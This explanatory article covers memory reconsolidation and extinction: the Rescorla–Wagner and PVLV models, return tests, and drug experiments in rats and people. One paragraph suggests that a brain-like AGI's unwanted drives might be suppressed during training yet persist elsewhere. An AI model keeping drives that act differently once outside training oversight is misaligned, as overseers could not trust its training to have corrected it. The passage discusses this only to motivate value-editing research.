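# Memory reconsolidation and the rewriting of learned values, in brains and in brain-like AGI

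## What is a learned value, and why does extinction not remove it?

Memory reconsolidation is the hypothesised process by which a stored memory becomes stable again after a reminder has made it changeable. Interest in it is mostly clinical. Therapists would like to permanently weaken the learned link behind a phobia or a drug craving, and a drug or well-timed new learning might do this if recalling the link does open it to change for a few hours. Researchers have tried this in animals and people, but many attempts to repeat the early successes have failed. A more speculative question is whether engineers could make a comparable edit in an artificial intelligence that had learned its motives in roughly the way a brain does.

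Both projects start from the practical question of whether anyone can rewrite a value that an animal has learned, or whether later experience can only overrule it.

### How a cue gains value

Learned values come from conditioning. Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell came before food, and in time the bell alone made them salivate. Food, like a shock or a dose of a drug, is an outcome, meaning an event that matters to the animal without any learning (technically, an unconditioned stimulus, or US). The bell is a cue, a stimulus that has come to predict an outcome (a conditioned stimulus, or CS). A cue's learned value is how good or bad it has become to the animal through its past link with an outcome.

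Researchers can condition fear in much the same way. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* (Anderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 242 studies, most of which follow one pattern. A volunteer sees two neutral pictures or coloured lamps. A shock, a scream or a loud noise repeatedly follows one and never the other, which serves as a control. The experimenter counts the conditioning as successful if the volunteer's skin conductance, startle reflex or own ratings come to show fear of the first but not of the control.

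In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put the growth of such a value into one line:

change in value = learning rate × (outcome received − outcome expected)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error, and the learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the error each trial corrects. In fear conditioning, the value measures how strongly a tone predicts a shock, so a higher value means a more feared tone. For example, if the tone's value starts at 0, the shock has size 1 and the learning rate is 0.2, the error on the first pairing is 1 and the value rises to 0.20. On the second pairing the error is 0.80 and the value rises to 0.36. Each pairing removes a fifth of the remaining error, so the value after *n* pairings is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or about 0.89 after ten. Further pairings add little because little error remains.

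When several cues appear together, the rule adds up their values and computes a single error from the total. In *PVLV*, a 2007 modelling paper, O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues write the prediction as a weighted sum over the cues present and correct each cue's weight by the learning rate times that shared error. How much a cue gains therefore depends on what the other cues already predict. If a light is added to the tone, which already stands at 0.89, and the same shock follows the pair, the light gains 0.2 × 0.11, or about 0.02. It would have gained 0.20 if paired with the shock by itself. This effect, called blocking, is one of the main reasons to think that animals learn from errors rather than simply counting coincidences.

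The rule also has a plausible physical counterpart. Certain midbrain cells release dopamine in short bursts when a reward is better than expected and pause when it is worse, so their firing looks much like the quantity in brackets, though the resemblance has limits. *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy and colleagues, 2020) lists eleven findings that guided its model, many of which the simple rule has trouble explaining. One concerns what happens when the outcome stops coming.

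### Extinction, and four ways for the response to come back

The same arithmetic applies when the tone plays without the shock. The outcome is now 0, so the error equals minus the current value, and each tone lowers the value by a fifth. The value falls from 0.89 to about 0.10 after ten such tones and to 0.01 after twenty, and the animal stops freezing. Extinction is this fall in a learned response when the cue repeats without its outcome, and exposure therapy for phobias and post-traumatic stress relies on something very similar.

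Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a tone's learned value is a single number, and extinction erases the learning by returning that number to where it began. An extinguished tone should therefore behave like one the animal has never heard. But in all four standard tests of this prediction, known as return tests, the old response tends to come back.

Renewal is the return of an extinguished response in a different place. Experimenters label each design with three letters, for the rooms used in acquisition, extinction and the final test. In a 2005 experiment that Mollick and colleagues use as their benchmark, Corcoran and colleagues taught rats to expect food after a cue, then extinguished the response. Rats that had both extinction and the test in a second room (ABB) kept ignoring the food cup. Rats that returned to the first room for the test (ABA) started visiting the cup again. Surprisingly,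 so did rats tested in a third, new room (ABC) and rats that had acquisition and extinction in one room and the test in another (AAB), though neither group was tested in the acquisition room. Returning to the place of the original learning helps a little, and across the literature ABA renewal seems to be at least as strong as the other kinds, but leaving the place where extinction happened matters more.

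Spontaneous recovery is the return of the response after time has passed, usually a day. In reinstatement, the experimenter delivers the outcome, such as a shock or food, without the cue after extinction, and later presents the cue alone. A single delivery can bring the response back to near its old level. In the last test, rapid reacquisition, the experimenter pairs the cue and outcome again, and the animal learns the link faster than it did the first time.

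Of the four tests, renewal is the strongest evidence against erasure. The rat has only been moved to another room between the last extinction trial and the test, so whatever drives the response must already have been stored. Reinstatement is similar evidence, because the animal has had no new pairing of cue and outcome from which to relearn the link. But the effect depends on delivering the outcome and testing the cue in the same place, so part of what returns may be a new expectation that this place is dangerous. Rapid reacquisition is the weakest evidence, because an animal might relearn quickly just because it has learned to pay attention to the tone. The effect is also unreliable. Mollick and colleagues cite work by Ricker and Bouton in which long initial training favoured fast relearning and long extinction favoured slow relearning.

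Spontaneous recovery matters most for patients because it resembles relapse, and its mechanism is the least clear. The psychologist Mark Bouton treats it as a special case of renewal, in which the passage of time changes the context much as a move to a new place would. Anderson and colleagues found no agreed way to test for it. Among the brain-imaging studies, one tested people four hours after extinction and another after a month; one used four test trials and another used 120. Many laboratories also summarise the result with an index of how well extinction has lasted, but they compute it in several different ways, so one researcher may find an effect that another does not. The reviewers thought the studies were too different to pool into a single estimate. Claims to have abolished a fear, by any method, depend on these loosely standardised tests.

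The return tests show that much of the original learning survives extinction, so a model that explains extinction only as erasure of learned value is wrong. But recovery with time is often partial, and physiologists have seen synapses weaken as well as strengthen while animals learn, so some true unlearning may occur alongside whatever suppresses the response.

### PVLV: evidence for and evidence against

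PVLV stands for "primary value, learned value" (and sounds like "Pavlov"). It is a computational model of how the brain learns to predict outcomes and drives its dopamine signals. Its two-part design addresses a defect in the Rescorla–Wagner rule that is unrelated to extinction. In a trained animal, dopamine cells fire at the cue. The plain rule cannot produce this firing, because no reward is present at the moment of the cue, so the system would learn to predict no reward then. The best-known fix, temporal-difference learning, uses the error at one moment to train the prediction at the moment before, so the signal gradually moves back from the reward to the cue.

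O'Reilly and colleagues split the job between two systems instead. The primary-value system learns to expect the outcome itself and cancels the dopamine burst that an expected reward would otherwise cause. The learned-value system attaches value to cues. It learns only when a reward is present or expected, so a cue does not lose its value merely because the food comes later. They argue that this is more robust than a chain of predictions when the gap between cue and reward varies, like the gap between the jingle of a dog's leash and its walk.

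The 2007 equations still treated extinction as unlearning. When the primary-value system predicts a reward that doesn't arrive, the target for the learned-value system is zero, and the cue's weight falls toward zero. (A weight is the strength of a connection, the model's equivalent of the single number in the tone example.) Mollick and colleagues rebuilt the model in 2020, partly to fix this.

In the rebuilt version, the primary-value system sits in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the front of the brain. Some of its cells learn when a particular outcome is due. They directly inhibit the dopamine cells, which stops the burst for a reward that arrives on schedule. They also make the dopamine cells pause if the reward fails to appear, by acting through a small structure called the lateral habenula. The learned-value system sits in the amygdala, a region long associated with fear. Its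 basolateral part links cues to specific outcomes, distinguishing food from water and shock from nausea. Its central part reduces those links to one estimate of how likely the outcome is, and drives the dopamine burst when the estimate rises.

Both systems contain opponent pathways, in which one population of cells gathers evidence that a given outcome is coming and another gathers evidence that it is not. In the basolateral amygdala, Mollick and colleagues call these acquisition cells and extinction cells. The output of the central amygdala is, in effect, acquisition activity minus extinction activity. The two kinds of cell carry different dopamine receptors. For food, dopamine bursts strengthen connections onto acquisition cells and pauses strengthen connections onto extinction cells; for shock, the reverse is true. Mollick and colleagues describe the evidence for this scheme as considerable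 but circumstantial.

During extinction of a food cue, the cue activates the acquisition cells, and a burst of dopamine follows. When no food arrives at the expected time, nothing offsets the expectation in the ventral striatum, so it excites the lateral habenula, and the dopamine cells pause. The pause strengthens the connections from the cue and the surroundings onto the extinction cells. Over many trials, the extinction cells become active enough to suppress the acquisition cells, and the net estimate drops, but the weights from the cue onto the acquisition cells stay largely intact. If this account is right, silencing the relevant cells in the ventral striatum should impair extinction even in an animal with a healthy amygdala, because there would be no pause to learn from.

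On any given trial an infinite number of things fail to happen, but the animal should learn about only one of them. The model solves this problem by giving each extinction cell a permissive signal from the acquisition cells for the same outcome, so evidence of an outcome's absence accumulates only if the animal expects that outcome to some degree. In the model, extinction therefore depends on the surviving memory.

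The other important piece of wiring in the model is that signals about the surroundings reach the basolateral amygdala only through the extinction cells, and acquisition cells respond to the cue wherever it occurs. This is based on recordings that Cyril Herry and colleagues published in 2008, in which only extinction cells received connections from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area that seems to send the amygdala information about context. In the same recordings, however, connections from the hippocampus, which also carries information about place, ran only to the acquisition cells. Mollick and colleagues leave out this hippocampal route and call the omission an intentional oversimplification. Damaging the hippocampus abolished renewal in some experiments and left it intact in others, so those experiments don't settle its role either.

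Mollick and colleagues used this wiring to simulate two of the four return tests. The model relearns an extinguished food cue faster than it first learned it, mainly because the connections onto the extinction cells weaken quickly once the food comes back. It also reproduces renewal, with the response staying low in the ABB design and returning in ABA, AAB and ABC. Renewal is perhaps the less impressive result, because the modellers had decided in advance that only the extinction cells would receive information about which room the animal was in. The simulation shows that such wiring would be enough to produce renewal, but it adds little to the case that brains do it this way, which still depends on the recordings.

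Mollick and colleagues discuss spontaneous recovery and reinstatement without simulating them. For spontaneous recovery, they suggest that an animal's internal sense of context may drift with time, so that a day later it is in effect in a different context. The fading of short-lived synaptic changes may also contribute. For reinstatement, they offer an account they call speculative, in which the unexpected outcome revives a representation of that outcome as a goal, and this puts the memory of extinction at a disadvantage when the cue next appears. A summary sentence late in the paper lists reinstatement with renewal and rapid reacquisition as if all three had been simulated, but the results section shows that reinstatement was not. Both extinction simulations also involve food. Mollick and colleagues expect the extinction of fear to follow largely the same pattern but did not simulate it,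 and they stress elsewhere that learning about punishment does not mirror learning about reward. For example, dopamine cells keep pausing for a puff of air to the face even after long training in which the animal could predict every puff.

Other models besides PVLV also keep the old memory. In 2007 David Redish and colleagues proposed that an animal which repeatedly misses an expected reward infers that it is in a new situation, stores it separately, and learns that the cue means nothing there. Samuel Gershman and Yael Niv later generalised the idea into a theory in which animals continually infer which hidden cause is producing their experience. Mollick and colleagues regard their separation of inputs as a biological version of the same idea. The models locate this process in different parts of the brain, but in all of them the cue keeps its old value and extinction adds new learning.

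### The tone with two weights

Adding a second number to the tone example is enough to illustrate the whole idea. Ten pairings with shock have given the tone an acquisition weight of 0.89. Suppose all the extinction trials then take place in the training room. Each tone without a shock leaves the acquisition weight unchanged and adds to an extinction weight, which is subtracted from the acquisition weight only in that room. At the same learning rate, the extinction weight reaches 0.80 after ten trials and 0.88 after twenty, and it levels off at 0.89.

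| Where the tone sounds | Acquisition weight | Extinction weight acting there | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training room, before extinction | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Training room, after extinction | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Anywhere else, after extinction | 0.89 | 0 | 0.89 |

During extinction, the two-weight and one-number accounts both give a net value of about 0.10 after ten unaccompanied tones and 0.01 after twenty. An experimenter or therapist who watched the fear fall in the training room could not tell which account was true. Their predictions differ only when the animal is moved elsewhere, where the one-number account still gives 0.01 and the two-weight account gives 0.89.

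The second number also explains fast relearning. If the shock returns in the training room and the extinction weight falls at a rate of 0.4, twice the original learning rate, four pairings restore a net value of 0.87. Four pairings raised the value of a new tone only to 0.59. The rate of 0.4 is only illustrative, but in the model, too, this weakening is faster than the original learning. Nearly all of the recovery comes from removing the extinction weight.

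Rewriting the value of the tone means lowering the acquisition weight of 0.89 itself, so that the response stays low in every room. More extinction will not do that in this example, because once the net value in the training room is 0, there is no prediction error left to learn from. Extinction in many rooms would lower the response in more places, but each new room would need its own training, and the acquisition weight would still be 0.89.

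Neither PVLV nor the larger model that has grown out of it offers a mechanism for such a change. Reconsolidation is absent from the phenomena that Mollick and colleagues simulated and from the eighteen others that they list as lying within the model's explanatory scope. The reason is visible in the learning rule for the amygdala:

change in weight = learning rate × recent activity of the cue × (1 + size of the dopamine signal) × change in the receiving cell's activity

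This expression does not depend on how old a weight is or how recently a cue has brought it into use. A weight in PVLV has no stable state for a reminder to disturb, so a modeller who wanted reconsolidation would have to add one. PVLV now forms the reinforcement-learning core of a broader model of how an agent picks a goal and commits to it. The overview page for that model, Computational Cognitive Neuroscience's *Rubicon*, mentions neither extinction nor reconsolidation, and its passage on the amygdala is still a to-do note. The claim that a reminder can expose the original memory to change therefore gets no support from this family of models and has to rest on experiments with animals and people.

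A brain-like AGI is a possible future general AI built on learning algorithms similar to the brain's. It would have a reward function, a fixed part that scores what happens, and these scores would train its learned values, much as food and pain train a rat's. If those values were each stored in two weights, as the tone's value is, further training could suppress an unwanted drive in the training setting but leave it intact everywhere else. This possibility is one motive for proposals to edit the values directly. The argument is an analogy, and it depends on the assumption that such a system would store what it had learned the way PVLV does.

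## What shows that a retrieved memory can be changed?

In the 1990s, few neuroscientists would have expected retrieval to make a memory changeable. The standard view was that a new memory is fragile for a few hours and then settles into a lasting form, a process called consolidation. *An update on memory reconsolidation updating* (Lee, Nader and Schiller, 2017) describes three kinds of evidence for consolidation. First, an electroconvulsive shock or a drug that stops cells making protein impairs a memory if the animal receives it soon after learning. Second, learning something that competes with the memory soon afterwards also impairs it. Third, some substances, such as strychnine, improve retention. None of these treatments works after a longer delay, so it seemed natural to conclude that a consolidated memory was fixed, even when recalled.

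Joseph LeDoux, whose laboratory in New York studied fear in rats, says in The Scientist's *Manipulating Memory* that he told Karim Nader, a postdoctoral researcher there, not to bother testing whether recall makes an old memory fragile again. Nader did the experiment anyway and reported a month later that it had worked.

### The early evidence

By then the idea was three decades old. In 1968 James Misanin, Ralph Miller and Donald Lewis taught rats to fear a noise by pairing it with a foot shock. A day later, when the memory should have been stable, they played the noise briefly and immediately gave the rats an electroconvulsive shock. Later tests showed that the fear memory was impaired. Rats that received the electroconvulsive shock without first hearing the noise kept their fear.

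The noise in this experiment was a reminder, a brief re-exposure to the cue, place or outcome, meant to reactivate a stored memory. In 1997 Jean Przybyslawski and Susan Sara used a reminder that involved no shock or fear. Their rats had learned to collect food in an eight-arm maze, and the reminder was a run through it. After the run, the experimenters gave some of the rats a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which admit calcium into neurons and help the connections between neurons to change. Those rats performed worse the next day. In *Attenuation of Emotional and Nonemotional Memories after their Reactivation*, Przybyslawski, Roullet and Sara (1999) then studied receptors for noradrenaline, a chemical messenger involved in arousal, in both the maze and a task based on foot shocks.

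These results had limited influence. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* (Bellfy and Kwapis, 2020) describes the 1968 discovery as essentially forgotten until 2000. One weakness was that an electroconvulsive shock or an injected drug reaches the whole brain, so the experiments could not show where the memory had changed or which process had failed.

### The experiment of 2000

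In *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*, Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000) studied a memory whose likely location they knew. Learning to fear a tone depends on the lateral and basal parts of the amygdala. Infusing anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein synthesis, into these areas shortly after training prevents the fear from consolidating. They asked whether the same infusion would affect a memory that had already consolidated.

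The basic design takes three days. On the first, a rat hears a tone and receives a foot shock. On the second, it hears the tone once in an unfamiliar box, without a shock. Immediately afterwards, the experimenter infuses either anisomycin or a drug-free solution into the amygdala. On the third, the rat hears the tone again and the experimenter measures freezing, in which a frightened rat stops all movement except breathing. Because the rat has never been shocked in the new box, any freezing there is mostly a response to the tone.

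Rats given anisomycin after the reminder froze less on the third day than rats given the drug-free solution. The result was the same when the reminder came 14 days after training, so the drug was not just disrupting the end of the original consolidation.

The drug-free group is necessary because the reminder causes slight extinction. In the tone example, with a learning rate of 0.2, one tone without a shock would lower a value of 0.89 to 0.71. Both groups heard that tone, so the extinction it caused cannot explain the difference between them.

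Another group received anisomycin on the second day without hearing the tone, and its memory survived. If the drug had damaged the amygdala, or had left the rats unable to freeze a day later, these rats should have frozen as little as those given the drug after the tone. This control is probably the most important, because it shows that the memory loss depended on retrieval and not on the drug alone.

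Rats infused six hours after the reminder also kept the memory. They received the drug closer to the test than the rats infused immediately, so if anisomycin only had a lingering effect on behaviour, they should have done worse. The result also suggests that the memory is vulnerable for a few hours after the reminder, about as long as a new memory is.

The remaining control was a test four hours after the infusion. Rats that had received anisomycin still froze about as much as the others, and the deficit appeared only a day later. The drug therefore does not stop a rat from hearing the tone or from freezing, and it does not wipe out the memory at once. Blocking protein synthesis after the original learning produces the same pattern: the memory works for some hours and then fails to last. This similarity is the main reason the experimenters concluded that the memory had to be stored a second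 time.

Reminder-dependent amnesia is the loss of a learned response after a reminder plus an intervention such as a drug. Reconsolidation is a hypothesis about its cause, and researchers still dispute whether the drug removes the memory or makes it harder to express. The effect also does not always appear. *Lack of drug-induced post-retrieval amnesia for auditory fear memories in rats* reports experiments that did not find it with systemic injections of anisomycin and a similar drug, cycloheximide.

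Two other lines of evidence make it less likely that the 2000 result was a quirk of one drug. Bellfy and Kwapis list reports of reconsolidation in fish, honeybees, nematodes, snails, crabs, chickens, mice and people. Memories can also be strengthened after a reminder. Lee and colleagues point out that all three kinds of evidence for consolidation have counterparts after a reminder, including compounds that improve retention when given soon after retrieval but not later. Damage to the amygdala could explain forgetting but could hardly explain this improvement.

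### Does the fear come back?

Anisomycin might have worked by making the single unaccompanied tone a very effective extinction session. This would be surprising, because extinction is also a form of learning, and a drug that blocks lasting learning should weaken it. The return tests are a more direct check, since an extinguished fear tends to come back.

Sevil Duvarci and Nader applied these tests in 2004. The lost fear did not recover spontaneously, and an unsignalled shock did not reinstate it. They also produced amnesia after a reminder that paired the tone with its shock, which could not have started extinction because the rat expected the shock. The objection that anisomycin only speeds extinction therefore looks weak, although whether an experimenter sees recovery always depends on the length of the wait and the strength of the shock.

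*A Naturally-Occurring Histone Acetyltransferase Inhibitor Derived from Garcinia indica* describes a longer series of tests on one set of rats using garcinol, which blocks enzymes that loosen the packing of DNA so that a cell can read its genes. An hour after a reminder, the experimenters infused garcinol or a drug-free solution into the lateral amygdala. They tested the rats 3 and 21 hours later, and a week after that they tested for spontaneous recovery. They then gave three unsignalled shocks in a different box and tested for reinstatement the next day. Finally, they played the tone in another new box to test for renewal. The impairment lasted through all of these tests. The repeated testing is a drawback, since every tone played without a shock adds a little extinction, but the drug-free rats went through the same sequence.

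In the two-weight example, a fall in the acquisition weight itself would look like this, although a temporary loss of access to an unchanged weight might look the same for a while.

### Does the drug affect only the memory that the reminder brings back?

The no-reminder control cannot separate the effect of reactivating one memory from the effect of frightening the rat, because a tone that once predicted a shock does both. Perhaps a drug that reaches the amygdala while the rat is frightened weakens every fear memory stored there.

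In 2007 Valérie Doyère, LeDoux and colleagues tested two memories in the same animal. They taught rats to fear two distinct sounds, reminded them of only one, and then infused the lateral amygdala with a drug that blocks a chemical pathway involved in lasting changes in neurons. The rats later showed less fear of the sound they had been reminded of, but not of the other. General alarm, stress from the infusion or damage to the tissue would have affected both memories, so these are unlikely to explain the result.

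The experimenters also recorded the amygdala's electrical responses to the sounds. Retrieval strengthened the response to the reminded sound but not to the other, and the drug that disrupted reconsolidation also reduced this strengthening. This evidence is correlational, since the weaker response might be a result of reduced fear rather than its cause. But the same small region held both memories, and the same kind of shock had created them, so the selectivity suggests that retrieval makes particular connections changeable and leaves others in the region alone.

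Bellfy and Kwapis describe a task from their own research that does not involve fear, in which mice learn the positions of two identical objects and, a day later, find that one of them has moved. Anisomycin in the hippocampus after this second session impaired memory for the original positions as well as for the new one. This is easier to explain if the mice had added the new position to the old memory than if they had stored it separately. The experimenters also used a molecular marker of recent activity and found a strong overlap between the neurons active in the original memory and those active in the second session. This overlap is weaker evidence than the drug result, because recognising the place might by itself reactivate the old neurons.

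This kind of learning differs from extinction as Mollick and colleagues model it, where separate cells store the new evidence. An animal could well learn in both ways, and Bellfy and Kwapis think that extinction itself partly updates the original memory.

### Taking a memory apart and putting it back

Neuroscientists who accept reconsolidation divide it into two steps. In destabilisation, a reminder makes the stored memory changeable. In restabilisation, neurons make new protein and the memory becomes durable again. Experiments on both steps mostly concern synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, and especially their AMPA receptors, the channels that carry most of the fast signal.

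At rest, many AMPA receptors contain a component called GluA2, which keeps calcium out and helps hold the receptor in place. After a reminder, neurons temporarily replace these receptors with less stable ones that lack GluA2 and let calcium in. Calcium also enters through NMDA receptors, and it activates CaMKII, an enzyme that seems to help start protein breakdown at the synapse. The cell attaches a small tag, ubiquitin, to the proteins to be destroyed, and a structure called the proteasome dismantles them. This removes part of the synapse's scaffolding, so the synapse can change.

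Researchers infer the order of these events by blocking them one at a time. Preventing neurons from withdrawing GluA2 receptors also prevents the usual rise in protein breakdown, so the receptor exchange probably comes earlier. Blocking the enzyme CaMKII likewise prevents the rise in proteasome activity, so CaMKII presumably acts before the proteasome. Bellfy and Kwapis conclude from the same finding that it acts after.

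The clearest evidence that destabilisation is a separate step comes from a 2008 experiment that combined two drugs. After a reminder, researchers gave animals anisomycin together with a proteasome inhibitor. Anisomycin alone caused amnesia, but the memory survived when the proteasome was also blocked. If anisomycin simply destroyed memories in active neurons, a second drug that interferes with the neurons' proteins should not have rescued them. The rescue makes sense if the memory was never destabilised, so the cell had nothing to rebuild.

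Restabilisation depends on new protein, some of which neurons seem to make near the synapse under the control of a pathway called mTOR. In some experiments it also requires new gene transcription, and blocking CREB, a protein that switches on the genes involved, impairs it. The evidence on transcription is less consistent, as one group found that restabilising a fear memory needed new protein but no new gene transcripts. Reconsolidation also seems to differ from the original consolidation. A 2004 experiment found that consolidation needed the growth factor BDNF but not the gene regulator Zif268, while reconsolidation needed Zif268 but not BDNF.

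An intervention that aims to weaken a memory therefore needs a reminder that destabilises the memory, and then something that interferes with its restabilisation or gives it different content to store. After a reminder alone, the memory destabilises and settles again, perhaps a little stronger. A drug alone has no effect because the synapse is stable, as in the no-reminder group in the 2000 study. Some drugs can even protect the memory if given at the wrong time. Blocking NMDA receptors before a reminder usually prevents destabilisation, so a later dose of anisomycin has no effect. Yet Przybyslawski and Sara impaired a maze memory by blocking the same receptors after the reminder. The receptors may serve both destabilisation and restabilisation, or the two kinds of memory may differ.

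A rat's behaviour at the reminder may not show whether its fear memory has been destabilised. In 2006 Cyrinne Ben Mamou and colleagues gave rats a general AMPA blocker, which suppresses freezing when the tone plays, and the memory still became vulnerable to anisomycin. Other experiments have found that general AMPA blockers interfere with memory updating, so the point is not settled.

This makes a failed experiment hard to interpret. If fear survives a reminder and a drug, either the reminder did not destabilise the memory or the drug did not stop it from stabilising again, and the animal freezes at the test in both cases. Lee and colleagues therefore call for direct markers of destabilisation, so that researchers need not infer it from behaviour alone. Without such a marker, researchers can too easily explain away any negative result by assuming that the memory was never destabilised.

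### New compounds in 2025 and 2026

Anisomycin is useful for testing the idea but is an unlikely treatment, since cells everywhere need to make protein. In recent rat studies, some researchers have looked for compounds with narrower effects. Ciobanu, Mota Caseiro and colleagues (2025), in *Negative allosteric modulation of mGlu7 disrupts fear memory reconsolidation and glutamatergic signaling*, studied ADX71743, a compound that dampens the receptor mGlu7. This receptor sits on the sending side of a synapse and controls how much of the messenger glutamate a neuron releases.

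Male rats received three pairings of a tone and a shock. A day later they heard the tone once in a different box, and ten minutes after that the experimenters infused the compound into the lateral amygdala of 11 rats and a drug-free solution into that of 10 controls. Three days later, in a third box, the treated rats froze much less than the controls over five tones. The result was F(1,19) = 30.9, which gives a partial eta-squared of about 0.62, meaning that the treatment accounts for roughly 62% of the variation between rats that other factors in the analysis don't explain. That is a large effect, but estimates from groups this small often shrink in repeat experiments. In two further rats the infusion missed the target, and their fear did not fall.

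The compound still worked when the experimenters gave it four hours after the reminder, but not when they waited 24 hours. The period of vulnerability seems to end between those times, which is compatible with the six-hour limit that Nader and colleagues found.

The most informative experiment gave 51 rats injections under the skin, in four groups that differed in whether they received the compound and whether they received a reminder. Only the rats that received both lost much of their fear. The reported interaction, F(1,272) = 20.7, has far more degrees of freedom than there were rats, so the analysis seems to have treated several readings from the same animal as independent, which overstates the certainty. The pattern across the four groups is still the one that reconsolidation predicts.

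Six days after the retention test, the experimenters gave each rat a single unsignalled shock, and the next day they played the tone. Rats that had received both the compound and the reminder froze for 20.4% of the time, less than the other groups but more than the 5.2% before any conditioning. Ciobanu and colleagues conclude that the memory had weakened without disappearing. For comparison, they had excluded any rat that froze for less than 20% of the time at the reminder, because they judged that it had not learned to fear the tone.

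They also tried to repeat the 2007 selectivity result. Rats learned to fear a 5 kHz tone and a 15 kHz tone, then received the compound after one and a drug-free solution after the other, and later froze less to the tone paired with the compound. The experimenters varied the order of the treatments but paired the compound with the 5 kHz tone for every rat, so a difference in how frightening rats find the two pitches could have contributed to the result. The experiment by Doyère and colleagues is therefore better evidence of selectivity.

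Experiments on slices of rat brain suggest a possible explanation for the compound's effect. Repeated stimulation strengthened the connections from the thalamus, which relays sound, to the lateral amygdala until their response reached 173% of its starting level. ADX71743 prevented this strengthening. If a memory needs the same strengthening to restabilise after a reminder, the compound should prevent that too. This remains an inference, because the slice experiments did not involve recalling a memory. The compound also changed signalling in neurons from people who had surgery for epilepsy. This shows that the receptor is active in human tissue, but not that blocking it would alter a human memory.

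The second recent compound is ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew that contains DMT and substances that slow its breakdown. In *Ayahuasca Impairs Fear Memory Reconsolidation and Promotes Rapid Structural Plasticity*, Daneluz, dos Santos and colleagues (2026) gave male rats three shocks in a chamber and returned them to it for three minutes the next day as a reminder. The rats received ayahuasca or water through a feeding tube either 20 minutes before the reminder or 3 hours after it. In a test one day after the reminder, the 21 rats given ayahuasca froze less than the 20 given water, and the timing made little difference. The treatment had an eta-squared of 0.41, which pools freezing at the reminder and the test.

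Because the rats received ayahuasca before the reminder, the drug might have calmed them so that they paid less attention to the chamber. This is less likely because, in a separate set of rats in the same study, those given ayahuasca beforehand froze just as much at the reminder as those without it. But the behavioural experiment had no group that received ayahuasca without a reminder, and it ended one day after treatment without testing whether the fear returned. Its results therefore cannot separate interference with reconsolidation from a general effect of the drug on fear the next day. Its support for reconsolidation depends heavily on the team's earlier work with the same dose and on the controls in other laboratories' experiments.

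The brain measurements are harder still to interpret. A day after treatment, rats given ayahuasca had more dendritic spines, the small outgrowths on which neurons receive signals, in several parts of the hippocampus. In the dentate gyrus, one of these parts, the difference was more than three standard deviations. Daneluz and colleagues suggest that the effect on fear depends on such changes. However, earlier work had found that a single dose of DMT increases spines in rats. The study had no group that received the brew without a reminder, so the extra spines could be a side effect of the drug unrelated to the fear memory.

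## When does retrieval make a memory changeable?

If an experimenter prolongs or repeats a reminder that leaves out the shock, the animal must eventually start to learn that the cue is now harmless. After a different reminder, the drug that caused amnesia in Nader's rats can have no effect or even preserve the fear.

### One procedure, three results

In 2004 Akinobu Suzuki and colleagues shocked mice in a box, returned them to it a day later without a shock, and then gave some of them anisomycin. After a one-minute return, the drug had no effect. After three minutes it caused amnesia, and treated mice froze less at a later test than untreated mice. After 30 minutes the effect reversed, because untreated mice had lost much of their fear through extinction while treated mice were still afraid. *The lateral neocortex is critical for contextual fear memory reconsolidation* later used the one-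 and three-minute returns as the starting point for choosing its own reminders.

The reversal makes sense if anisomycin blocks the storage of whatever the animal has just been learning or recalling. After three minutes in the box, a mouse still mostly expects a shock, so the fear memory has to restabilise. After 30 minutes it has mostly learned that no shock is coming, and the drug stops that new learning from lasting. Eisenberg and colleagues had seen the same reversal in 2003 in medaka, a small fish. They proposed a rule called trace dominance, in which the drug harms whichever memory controls the animal's behaviour at the time of treatment. *The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman, Monfils and colleagues, 2017) lists similar results in mice, rats and crabs.

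*On the transition from reconsolidation to extinction of contextual fear memories* describes a finer series in rats, with returns of 3, 5, 10, 20 or 30 minutes. An injection of MK-801, which blocks NMDA receptors, followed each return. After a three-minute return, the treated rats froze less than the controls the next day (p = 0.014). The drug had no effect at lengths between those where it disrupted reconsolidation and those where it disrupted extinction. A reminder can therefore fail to make a memory changeable because it is too short, or because it falls into this gap, where the fear memory apparently can no longer be disrupted and extinction has not yet taken hold.

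Suzuki and colleagues also found that anisomycin had less effect on older memories and on memories formed with more training. Researchers call such limits boundary conditions, the circumstances thought to determine whether a reminder destabilises a memory. These limits seem to depend on the length of the reminder. In *Hippocampal neurogenesis enhancers promote forgetting of remote fear memory after hippocampal reactivation*, experimenters infused anisomycin into the hippocampus of mice after returning them to the training box. A day after training, a three-minute return was enough for the drug to impair the memory. Four weeks after training, three minutes no longer worked but ten minutes did.

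### Does the animal have to be surprised?

Time in the box probably matters because of what the animal learns there. In 2004 María Eugenia Pedreira and colleagues, who worked with crabs, proposed that a reminder destabilises a memory only if events differ from what the animal expects. *Contextual memory reactivation modulates Ca2+-activity network state in a mushroom body-like center* describes the usual task. A shape resembling a bird of prey passes overhead 15 times, and the crab gradually stops running away and freezes instead. It links the danger to the place, so returning it there acts as a reminder. Pedreira and colleagues found that a drug that blocks protein synthesis could disrupt the memory only if the return visit ended without the expected danger.

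Something similar seems to hold for memories that don't involve fear. In *Repeated Labilization-Reconsolidation Processes Strengthen Declarative Memory in Humans*, volunteers memorised syllables. Two closely spaced reminders that gave the cue without its answer improved later recall. Two reminders that included an answer did not, although they also made the volunteers retrieve the material. If the improvement comes from destabilising and restabilising the memory, then retrieval without surprise was not enough to trigger that process.

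Dieuwke Sevenster, Tom Beckers and Merel Kindt applied the idea to human fear in 2013. They showed volunteers a picture three times, followed by a shock every time for one group and only once for another. A day later, both groups saw the picture once more, with a shock, and then took propranolol, a heart drug that blocks noradrenaline receptors and has had mixed results against learned fear. Fear fell in the second group but did not change in the first, which had stronger reason to expect the shock. Extinction cannot explain the fall, because the reminder included a shock. On this prediction-error account, retrieving a memory does not always destabilise it, so a person can show fear of the picture while the memory behind it stays stable.

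The amnesia that Duvarci and Nader produced with a tone and its expected shock is harder to reconcile with the prediction-error account. The account could still be right if their rats had not finished learning, because the error becomes small only after many pairings. How surprising a reminder is therefore depends on how much the animal had already learned, which experimenters can only estimate from its behaviour.

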